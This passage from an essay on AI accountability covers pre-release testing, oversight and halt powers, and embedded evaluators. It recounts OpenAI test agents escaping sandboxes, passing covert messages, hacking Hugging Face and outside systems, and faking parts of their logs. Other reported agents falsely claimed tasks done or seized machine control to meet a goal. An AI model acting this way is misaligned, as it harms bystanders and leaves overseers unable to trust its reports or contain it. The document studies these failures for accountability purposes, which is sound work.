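A better approach is to change one detail at a time. For example, a tester could tell the model in half of the runs that the target is real, then compare how often it attacks in each half. If the rates are the same, the model's belief that the target was fake becomes a less convincing excuse for the attacks. That excuse would still be possible, since the model may have treated the statement as part of the exercise.

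If a model followed the Spec's rule about treating side effects as real, its behaviour in a test would be a better guide to its behaviour elsewhere, whether or not it had worked out that it was being tested. But a tester would first need to know whether the model had learned the rule, and finding that out is one purpose of the test.

According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), the company's fixed evaluations are limited because models may recognise that they are being tested and because the results may not carry over to the real world. OpenAI also monitors models during training and staff use, simulates deployment, and has auditors try to provoke bad behaviour. Using several methods is sensible because each has different weaknesses. A simulation, for instance, is less realistic than actual use, but a model in actual use can do damage.

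### From a test result to a release

A test result prevents harm only if someone acts on it. Most large developers have tried to ensure that happens by setting *capability thresholds*, levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, finds these thresholds in the safety policies of nine companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI.

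OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. If a model reaches High, the company will not deploy it until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires such safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. A model that reaches a threshold can therefore still be released if its safeguards are judged sufficient, so it matters who makes that judgment. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

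In August 2026 these thresholds affected OpenAI's training decisions. Internal tests indicated that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release, partly because of that result and partly because its test agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run. It is hard to know whether the test result alone would have been enough.

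*Managing frontier AI risk* describes further checks. OpenAI takes a model through research, staff use and public release, and reviews both the model and its safeguards before moving to the next stage. The table follows the account in 日本時事新聞.

| Stage | What OpenAI checks before it begins | What it mainly relies on during it |
|---|---|---|
| Research | The summary gives no earlier stage to review | Isolation from the internet, and monitoring |
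| Staff use | Whether the model is aligned and easy to monitor, including how it handles replayed coding sessions | Alignment, classifiers that block misuse, and monitoring |
| Public release | More alignment and safety tests, automated attacks on the safeguards, and alerts from staff use; outside testers join in for the most capable models | Alignment, classifiers, and investigation after the event |

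The review before staff use is arguably the most important, because the model leaves isolation once it passes. Staff can then connect it to the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. OpenAI says this greatly changes the danger. A company that ran its serious tests only before public release would give staff this access before running them.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a legal minimum period, starting at 10 days and perhaps rising to 90, during which a company could use a new model only for safety testing. It argues that problems involving long tasks, memory or large groups of agents take time to appear, which fits what happened with OpenAI's long-running model. A fixed period can't guarantee that companies use the time well, but it would stop commercial pressure from shortening the tests to a few days.

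Some developers want to go beyond a list of passed tests and produce a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose. Other safety-critical industries already use safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration. It doubts they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complex new behaviour.

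The evaluator Apollo Research gives an idea of what such an argument would need to contain. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) focuses on subversion, which means a model's attempts to undermine its own alignment and controls or those of its successors. To continue safely, a developer has to be able to claim with confidence that:

1. training did not reward subversion;
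2. strong evaluations and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion suggest that the model has no tendency towards it;
3. the model never attempted subversion during internal use;
4. someone would detect subversive reasoning if it occurred.

Only the second claim rests mainly on ordinary tests. The first depends on training records, and the third depends on someone having watched the model while staff used it. A safety case for public release therefore needs evidence from ongoing answerability during that earlier staff use. If nobody kept the records or read them, the developer can't make the case, even if the model has done nothing wrong.

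### Who judges the developer?

In all of these arrangements, the developer chooses which risks to test for, sets the thresholds and judges its own safeguards. Singhal objects that this leaves "the party whose conduct is in question to decide which risks are tolerable". Singhal cites an international safety standard under which society's current values determine how much risk is tolerable. A developer's framework mainly checks whether a model has stayed within limits the company set. Singhal calls that security rather than safety, though it can still reduce real risks, for instance by restricting a model's access to dangerous tools.

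In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, from cyberattacks, and from loss of control over AI. It says that its approach to harmful manipulation is still at an early stage, and that many of those risks are better handled in other ways. There may be good reasons for treating manipulation differently, such as the difficulty of measuring it, but the people whom a model might manipulate had no say in how much attention the risk should get.

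A company's judgment of its own models has some value. OpenAI paused training partly because of its own test results. The chair of its board's safety committee, Zico Kolter, testified that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", as the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) reports. OpenAI gave something up in these decisions, so its internal checks are not purely for show. But outsiders can't tell from them how many other delays a more independent judge would have requested.

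The usual reply to the objection is that outsiders can check the developer's work. AISI and Gray Swan both write their own tests, and Gray Swan's results embarrassed several companies. California has put a version of this outside checking into law. Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify* that the state trusts companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and gives government bodies the power to verify their claims. The law can turn a company's promise into a duty owed to the state, which improves on a voluntary policy. Singhal worries that such laws also entrench the arrangement, because the company still writes the promise.

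Outside evaluators also see less than the developer does. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that they have mostly tested models through external interfaces before deployment. Evaluators can then give a model tasks and record its answers, but they can't see whether training rewarded subversion or what the model did when staff used it, so they largely can't check two of Apollo's four claims. Companies have begun to let evaluators work inside, although OpenAI's pilot appears more restrictive than the "employee level" access its chief executive promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

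Even with perfect access, external evaluators could answer only part of the objection. They can establish that a model breaks into a test network nine times out of ten, or that a safeguard fails 1.4% of the time, but expertise in testing doesn't give them the authority to decide whether that risk is acceptable to impose on the public. Some lawmakers want a regulator to approve the most capable models before release, which would at least give that decision to a public body.

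### Harm that depends on how people use the model

Facts about a model before its release may not predict the harm that follows. Paz (2025), in *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance*, argues that harm arises from the interaction between a model, the way an organisation deploys it and the surroundings, not from the model alone. For example, a hiring tool trained on fair data could still discriminate because of which applicants the employer puts through it, or how applicants change their behaviour in response. Testing the model by itself would not reveal this.

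Kasneci and Kasneci similarly argue that a system can pass tests of single answers and still fail over a long conversation, since a person can spread a harmful request across many innocent-looking messages. A system with a memory can also store something false or malicious in one session and treat it as fact weeks later. They recommend testing whole sequences of interaction, and regard safety as a property of the model and everything around it.

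This is a good argument against treating a test as a certificate of safety, but a less persuasive one against testing itself. If a model really can't break into a company network, it can't do so for any deployer. Capability tests can sometimes show a limit on the harm a model could do across many uses, provided the testers tried hard enough to bring out the ability. Tendencies depend much more on circumstances, though the tools a deployer adds can also increase capabilities.

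A developer's tests don't relieve the deployer of its own duty to test an agent before it acts. The developer can't foresee every workplace, but the deployer knows which tools its agent has, what it remembers and whom it could hurt. In the research group whose agent declined meetings, the developer could have tested whether the agent follows instructions in general, but only the head of the group could have tested whether her particular instructions would shut out a student.

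### Tests that expire or do damage

Test results go out of date quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on AISI's cyber range soon became a very poor guide to what AI could do to a well-defended network. The range is also now less useful for comparing the strongest models, because they always pass it.

The rules for acting on test results also become outdated. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI wrote most of its original Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and by August 2026 regarded it as obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously. A duty to test must therefore include a duty to replace the tests, because otherwise a developer could keep passing them long after they stopped measuring anything dangerous.

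AISI warns in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that progress has outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk, especially now that risks emerge during development itself.

Testing creates some of these risks, and more realistic tests can do more harm as well as reveal more. To find out whether an agent will break out of a restricted environment, testers have to put a capable agent in one and give it a reason to leave. If the barrier fails, the agent can reach people who don't know about the test, as happened to Hugging Face. AISI avoided this with GPT-6 Astra by simulating every action, but a simulation may give the model more clues that the situation isn't real.

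Testers have a duty to take precautions for outsiders before a test begins, such as checking that the practice network has no route to the internet. The test's safety purpose does not protect those outsiders from harm. If an agent gets out, whether anyone stops it depends on who is watching and whether they can shut it down.

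## Who answers for an AI system while it is running?

Watching an agent and being able to shut it down are separate arrangements, though companies tend to call both of them monitoring. The word covers at least four things:

1. *Automatic detection*: software scans what a system does and flags anything that looks wrong.
2. *Human review*: a person reads the flags, or the log behind them.
3. *Authority to stop*: a person can halt the system or take away its access, and has a duty to do so when necessary.
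4. *Explanation to outsiders*: someone outside the company has a right to ask what the system did and get a reply.

Suppose a company's AI sales agent starts emailing threats to strangers at night, and detection software flags the first email within minutes. If the flag goes to a folder that nobody has to open, the company has a record of the threats, but the strangers keep receiving them. If an analyst on duty reads the flag but can't stop the agent, she can phone her manager, and it would be unfair to blame her if he doesn't pick up. If she has the power and the duty to switch the agent off and doesn't, people can reasonably ask her why.

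The strangers also need a right to an explanation, because the company could fix the agent by morning and never tell them what happened. That right gives them a claim on the company even after the threats have stopped.

Detection and review make someone answerable only if someone also has to act on the results or explain them. Both are essential, because nobody can stop or explain something they haven't noticed. OpenAI used its authority to stop when it paused staff access to its long-running model. Outsiders know about the pause because OpenAI chose to publish an account of it.

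### Human oversight in European law

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret and override its output, and bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar. The level of oversight required depends on the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use.

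Article 14 therefore covers detection, review and the authority to stop, but not explanation to outsiders. Article 86 gives outsiders a right to an explanation if a deployer has used certain high-risk systems to make a decision that significantly affects them. Neither article is likely to help the student whose meetings an agent declined, because an email assistant probably doesn't count as high-risk.

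Article 14 of the Act was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to as late as December 2027 for most high-risk systems and August 2028 for those in regulated products such as medical devices.

### Why approving every step fails

The most obvious way to oversee an agent is to have a person approve each action, but this can take up much of that person's time. If the research group's agent handles 40 items of mail an hour and each takes a minute to approve, the group head would spend 40 minutes of every hour on approvals, so the agent would save her little time. She would probably also get worse at checking the agent's work. Baum and colleagues note that people who supervise automated systems for a long time become less attentive and get used to anomalies.

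Even if she never got tired, she could approve every step and still allow harm, because some harms only become visible across many actions. Students tend to ask for meetings at short notice, so their requests clash with appointments that journalists and collaborators made earlier. Each refusal is sensible because the slot is taken, but over a week it becomes clear that the agent is mostly turning away students. The agent may also have a good reason each time it sends someone an unpublished manuscript, but after half a dozen such emails, confidential work is circulating widely.

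A weekly review would reveal the pattern, but only after the students had gone a week without supervision.

### Setting the limits in advance

Baum and colleagues propose that the group head do much of her oversight before the agent starts work. Their process has three phases, which repeat for as long as she uses the agent.

In the *specification* phase, she writes down the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, what it should consider when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must leave a decision to her. For example, she might let it decline meetings but forbid it to forward unpublished work, tell it that supervising students matters more than talking to journalists, and require it to ask her before refusing the same student twice. She can test a draft on simulated mail first.

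In the *action* phase, the agent works within these limits without her, unless it meets one of the conditions for handing a decision back.

In the *inspection* phase, she looks for patterns across many actions and revises her instructions. This often reveals expectations she didn't know she had. For example, she may not think to write that students come first until she sees a week of refusals. Inspection also reveals cases her instructions left open, and gives the people affected a chance to object. Her revisions need to reach the agent quickly, or the next inspection will cover work it did under the old instructions.

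Baum and colleagues identify four ways in which this process can fail. The table applies them to the student.

| Failure | Example | Who has to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The group head never writes that students take priority | The group head |
| Translation | She writes it, but the software reduces it to a rigid rule that misses most students' requests | The provider |
| Compliance | The software represents her instruction correctly, but the agent turns students away regardless | The provider |
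| Inspection | The log shows the pattern, but she doesn't read it | The group head, or the provider if the log is unreadable |

The student sees the same refusals in all four cases, so someone else has to work out which failure occurred. If more than one did, the group head and the provider can each be fully answerable.

The log also has to record more than the agent's account of its work. Baum and colleagues cite a live test of deployed agents in which some reported that they had completed a task when they had not, so an overseer who read only those reports would have missed the failure.

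#### How much oversight is left while the agent runs?

This proposal moves much of the "during" stage to "before". For a single refusal, the group head sets the rules beforehand and reads the log afterward. Nobody does anything during the refusal unless the agent hands the decision back, under conditions she also chose in advance.

If the act is the whole deployment, inspection still takes place while the system is running, but only at intervals. At 40 items an hour, the agent would handle 1,600 items in a 40-hour week between inspections. If the group head failed to foresee a kind of harm when she wrote the conditions, it could continue through all 1,600. The student's ability to complain on Tuesday is therefore an important part of the oversight, because it doesn't depend on what she foresaw.

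#### The illusion of control

One objection is that these documents could create an illusion of control. The group head could produce written instructions, an inspection schedule and a record of revisions without any of them affecting what the agent did. Baum and colleagues call this "oversight theatre" and accept that it could happen under their proposal.

They reply that their approach at least makes the pretence easier to recognise. Instructions that give reasons look different from a checklist, and a real inspection involves looking for patterns instead of just filing records. The group head also has to answer for the harm whether or not her paperwork is in order. But someone has to be in a position to recognise the pretence, so these features won't help much if she is the only person who reads the records.

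Baum and colleagues also think the evidence suggests that current agents don't meet the technical conditions for this kind of oversight. If high-risk uses can't be overseen effectively without it, they say, companies should delay those uses until the conditions can be met. They leave open whether Article 14 would require such a delay.

### The power to halt

Baum and colleagues write about one person supervising one or more agents, and leave aside cases where the overseer is an institution. In a large AI company, several people could notice that a model is misbehaving and each assume that someone else will stop it, so the company needs to decide in advance who can order a halt.

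OpenAI's August pause was the first time it had stopped any AI development over safety concerns, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI says a central system can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

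Those 35 seconds start when someone gives the order, so they exclude the time it takes to notice that the model has done something wrong and decide to stop it. According to SmarterX's *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training*, OpenAI set a goal in August of raising an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. If an alert took 30 minutes and someone ordered a halt immediately, the 35 seconds would be only about 2% of the total delay. Faster detection and a person willing to give the order at once would therefore shorten the delay more than a faster switch would.

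Detection also takes a lot of computing power, which SmarterX puts at roughly 20% of the amount needed to run the models being monitored. The company pays for this computing power, but much of the benefit goes to outsiders whom the models might otherwise harm, so a company under commercial pressure has a reason to monitor less than it should. A halt order only works on models that the company runs itself, so it can't stop copies that other people have downloaded.

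It is less clear who could have demanded the August pause if OpenAI hadn't wanted one. Fortune reports that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had committed the company to pausing development once a model reached the Critical threshold. But OpenAI was already rewriting that document, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Laws like California's can help a state hold a company to its published policy, but they are a weaker check if the company can change that policy.

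Anthropic argued that its guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. That may be true, but Anthropic was judging its own models, as OpenAI was. Axios notes that neither company was stopping development altogether.

A company's managers answer to its board, and Petrin argues in *Corporate Accountability for AI* that both have continuing duties to oversee AI systems once these are in place. A successful lawsuit over harm from AI can be a red flag that obliges them to pay closer attention. But directors generally owe these duties to the company. If they ignored the red flag, shareholders might be able to sue on the company's behalf, but a bystander harmed by the system would need some other legal claim.

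### Evaluators inside the company

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on how a company behaves, such as whether it monitors every use of a model and how staff respond to alerts.

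In October 2026 Anthropic began to give a team from METR what it calls employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. Six METR employees have workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

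OpenAI followed in November with four organisations, which OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their tasks differ:

- Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, checking its four claims about subversion.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed.
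- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review the quality of OpenAI's alignment evaluations.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

All four can publish, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The table compares the terms of three of the placements. The METR row is based on Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), EconoTimes and METR. The Transluce row is based on its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's terms.

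| Placement | What the company can hold back | What the evaluator can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Certain sensitive findings, though Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions | Disclose that Anthropic made redactions, and whether any findings depended on the missing material |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Explain how the redactions affect its conclusions |
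| Transluce at OpenAI | Non-public information, and all results about models that OpenAI uses only internally | Publish which requests for access OpenAI refused, and take disputes to the board's safety committee |

In each case, the evaluator can ask the company for an answer and tell the public if it doesn't get one, but it can't force the company to answer. This is still an improvement on the contracts described in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), under which outside testers had to get written approval before publishing anything and the company treated results from unreleased models as confidential.

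#### What METR could publish

METR has shown that an evaluator with deep access can publicly contradict a company. Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for the risk that AI would automate AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold.

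Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from a companion report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, since both organisations worry about a race between developers. But readers have to trust METR's conclusions without seeing much of the evidence for them.

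Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also argues that METR's staff are too close to Anthropic's to meet the standard of independence expected of an accountant, and quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies.

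Gyges is right about authority. A bank supervisor's powers come from the law, and the bank can't end them by cancelling a contract. But Gyges goes too far in claiming that METR can't be a meaningful check. Gyges was writing in September, and METR's disagreement over the threshold two months later was the sort of finding a captured evaluator would have left out.

#### What OpenAI's evaluators can't see or say

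Transluce says its access is not comparable to the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to OpenAI's employees and that none can read its internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

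The limits on talking to staff seem especially harmful, because employees can point to problems an evaluator wouldn't have known to ask about. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can have a substantive conversation. An employee who is worried about a manager's decision may not want the company to know about that conversation. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI won't confirm something.

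The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is also a serious gap. These models can already act on the company's systems, and the public has no other way to examine them. The Transluce agreement does require that the board's safety committee receive the full, unredacted report. So directors could learn of a danger and demand an answer from OpenAI's managers, while bystanders might not know about the danger at all.

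According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's principles for outside assessments give companies time to fix problems before publication. This makes sense if publishing a flaw would help attackers exploit it. But if a model is already taking harmful actions, the people affected may need to know before the company has fixed the problem. Any legal duty to notify the authorities would be separate from the company's agreements with assessors.

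### The White House commitments

Some of these arrangements are also promises to the US government. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic, they pledged in it to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

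The government can now ask each company whether it has met the deadline. But the commitments are voluntary, so a company that missed the deadline would face embarrassment and political pressure, not a penalty under the Accord. The pledge may also be easy to meet. OpenAI says its four assessors fulfil its commitments under the Accord, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible, even though they fall short of what Altman promised.

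Auditors could also spend their first month without an agreed standard to check the companies against, because minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027.

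## Who was responsible when OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user of these agents, so it could not blame a customer for giving them bad instructions. It also had several warnings beforehand, which its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes in detail.

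The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to find a weakness in a piece of software and use it to retrieve a hidden string of text. OpenAI uses it to measure how well a model can hack and to decide what safeguards the model needs before release. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off the classifiers that would normally block hacking. It relied instead on isolating the agents in sandboxes, closed-off virtual computers with no direct access to the internet. But the agents could reach an internal service that supplied software packages, and that service could reach the internet.

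Two models took part, the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The research model did most of the damage.

### The warnings and the break-in

The first warning came during training. In May, agents began leaving notes for one another in the package service, and by 26 May some had used the service to get onto the internet. An internal team noticed both behaviours around that time.

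On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity on OpenAI's research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the package service as a message board and a route through the network. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

It continued for another week, until the agents overloaded and crashed the service late on 4 July. The next day, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it with tighter restrictions. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, and it resumed the tests on 7 July.

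Agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July. Over the next few days they exploited previously unknown software flaws, used login credentials that people had left exposed online, and shared their discoveries on a new message board. They got into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July and stayed until its security team cut them off on 13 July.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were behind it. OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its data was safe. On 19 July a new alert led OpenAI to discover that agents had taken over part of its research systems. While cleaning up, it found Hugging Face credentials in the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked some of them because of the break-in, which is how OpenAI learned on 20 July that its own agents were responsible (Willison,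 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

### What the agents damaged

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one. They downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for databases, cloud accounts and the company's internal messaging. They also copied some private data into public datasets on the site, where other people could have found it.

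Hugging Face says the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, all apparently connected to ExploitGym or a similar test. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and said it had checked its published software and found it clean. An agent altered one private code repository, but the change never reached a live product.

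The attack also affected outsiders other than Hugging Face. The agents took over an application that someone else was running on Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base for the attack. They also stored files in another person's account at a company that OpenAI has not named. OpenAI says none of its customers' data was affected, though it had to rebuild part of its research systems.

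### How far other accounts support OpenAI's

Hugging Face published a technical timeline in late July. The summary that Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. OpenAI dates the intrusion from 11 July, while Hugging Face also counts the two days the agents spent taking over other people's systems on the way. OpenAI's records show the first leak of Hugging Face's internal files at 04:38 on 11 July. The last action in Hugging Face's timeline was at 14:14 on 13 July, about two and a half days later. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* also says the agents were inside for about two and a half days. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's timeline, so the timeline is not completely independent.

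METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated more closely. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, analysed about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. Of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched, about 1,200 had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

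Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Many agents had already worked out their flags but wrongly assumed that OpenAI's scoring software would also check how they had obtained them. These agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had. Hugging Face inferred instead that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI's technical report similarly describes them as looking for solutions online. In a separate post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI accepts that trying to learn how the scoring worked was part of the explanation. If Wijk and colleagues are right, hiding the solutions better would not have been enough to prevent the attack.

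They also disagree about whether the agents tampered with the evidence. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had faked the record of some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts. The fakes they found were small, obvious experiments aimed at the automated scorer, so they probably don't undermine the overall account. But they mean that an investigator can't assume an agent's complete log is accurate.

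The third difference is over how many of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI found 198 tasks (22%) that none of its models had ever solved. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30% to 40% can't be solved in the intended way. Both figures could be right, because OpenAI's scorer counted a task as solved if an agent submitted the correct flag, however the agent had obtained it.

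The investigation has important limits. OpenAI chose the period it covered, could redact any non-public information, and provided about $400,000 in computing credits, though it paid no fee. The investigators could not run the research model, and they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack, to read most of the transcripts. For the worst incidents, METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations with much broader access, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

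OpenAI's handling of the earlier warnings was outside the scope of the investigation. Hugging Face can confirm what happened on its own servers, and Wijk and colleagues can confirm much of what the agents did, but the account of who saw what in May and June comes from OpenAI. What OpenAI reported is probably accurate, since it makes the company look bad, but OpenAI could have left out something worse.

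### Before which act?

The table dates these events relative to three different acts. Dating them all relative to release would put the break-in itself at the stage for taking precautions, because OpenAI runs ExploitGym to prepare for release.

| Event | Counting from the June test run | Counting from the restart on 7 July | Counting from public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents seen breaking rules in late May | Before | Before | Before |
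| Alert on 27 June | During | Before | Before |
| Compromised service discovered on 5 July | During | Before | Before |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, 11 to 13 July | After | During | Before |
| Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July | After | During | Before |

The last column can't be used to assign responsibility, because it places everything before the act even though Hugging Face had already lost data. It also has no date for the research model. OpenAI never planned to release that model, so a duty to make it safe by its release would never have come due.

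The test was a safety practice that itself harmed outsiders, so OpenAI had to take precautions to protect them before each run, whatever its release plans. Staff could have used the 27 June alert to stop the run in progress, and whoever approved the restart could have used it to judge whether the sandboxes were safe.

### Precautions before the restart

OpenAI says that it had tested its sandboxes and that the agents escaped by combining flaws nobody knew about. That is a reasonable excuse for the first escape in May, but a much weaker one for July, because agents had already used the same package service to reach the internet and had taken control of the service. Kiener assumes that people who develop AI have to guard against the risks normally associated with it, and by 7 July another escape through the package service was clearly a risk of this test.

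OpenAI's repairs closed the routes it had found, but many agents trained to hack still shared one service with a connection to the internet. This arrangement made the service worth attacking. After the break-in, OpenAI removed the service from this part of its research systems. It evidently could have done so in early July, though that would have interrupted research.

Some security researchers blamed a badly configured test environment, while Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the break-in the first autonomous agent cyberattack. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* argues that what OpenAI owes depends on which description is right. But both can be right, because nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face and people at OpenAI still failed to contain them.

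OpenAI could also have addressed the problem of impossible tasks. ExploitGym's creators had warned that some tasks might be unsolvable. The 198 tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. Many agents could keep working for days, and agents that used more computing power on their reasoning were more likely to end up on the board. Removing every unsolved task would have made ExploitGym worse at detecting new abilities, since a stronger model might solve some of them. It would have been better to reward agents for recognising that a task was impossible and stopping, which OpenAI says it is now training its models to do. This also has a drawback, because an agent might give up on a task it could have solved.

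Training had made these problems worse. OpenAI had trained the research model to be highly persistent and to work with other agents. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post showing a particular time, but it could not set the time through the website. The agent gave itself full control of the machine and changed the time. OpenAI says the model earned rewards in cases like this, and that such behaviour increased during at least one training run.

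According to Willison, OpenAI began training its "highly persistent" model on 11 June, about two weeks after the internal team saw agents misusing the package service. The new model had access to the same service and to the messages earlier agents had left there. The sighting in May was a warning about agents that were already running, and it also gave OpenAI a chance to protect the next model's training, which the company missed.

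Hugging Face also had something to explain, because it owed its users secure systems and the agents found serious flaws in them. It answered for this by telling its users what had happened, apologising for the disruption and fixing the flaws. The package service, made by the software company JFrog, also had flaws. But neither company had decided to run a hacking test. On Kiener's account, each contributor to a harm may have to answer for all of it, so Hugging Face's mistakes don't reduce what OpenAI owes.

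### Warnings while the agents were running

At least three times before the break-in, people at OpenAI noticed agents breaking out of their limits. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July incident did not realise that the message board existed or why it mattered. However, the team that saw the board in May and the staff who investigated the alert on 27 June had already identified it.

On 27 June, detection and human review both worked, but OpenAI seems to have lacked a clear rule about what staff had to do after such a finding. The on-call staff gave advice, but OpenAI doesn't say who had the final say or whether they knew about the sighting in May. Putting all the blame on them would be harsh, because an ExploitGym run is supposed to involve hacking, and some suspicious activity may have looked like a sign that the test was working.

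None of this creates a responsibility gap from Hugging Face's point of view, because OpenAI decides which of its employees receive information and which can stop a run. If the people who knew about the message board were not the ones with a duty to stop the tests, OpenAI had organised its oversight badly.

OpenAI published two accounts of these warnings on the same day. The technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* says that they "should have". OpenAI admits only in the second account that it failed to do something it ought to have done.

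OpenAI also had software that monitored models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct. It covered many training runs and most of the company's internal coding, but not these tests. Delangue said he was "not really sure" why any leading company wouldn't constantly monitor its agents' logs (Forlini, 2026, *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*).

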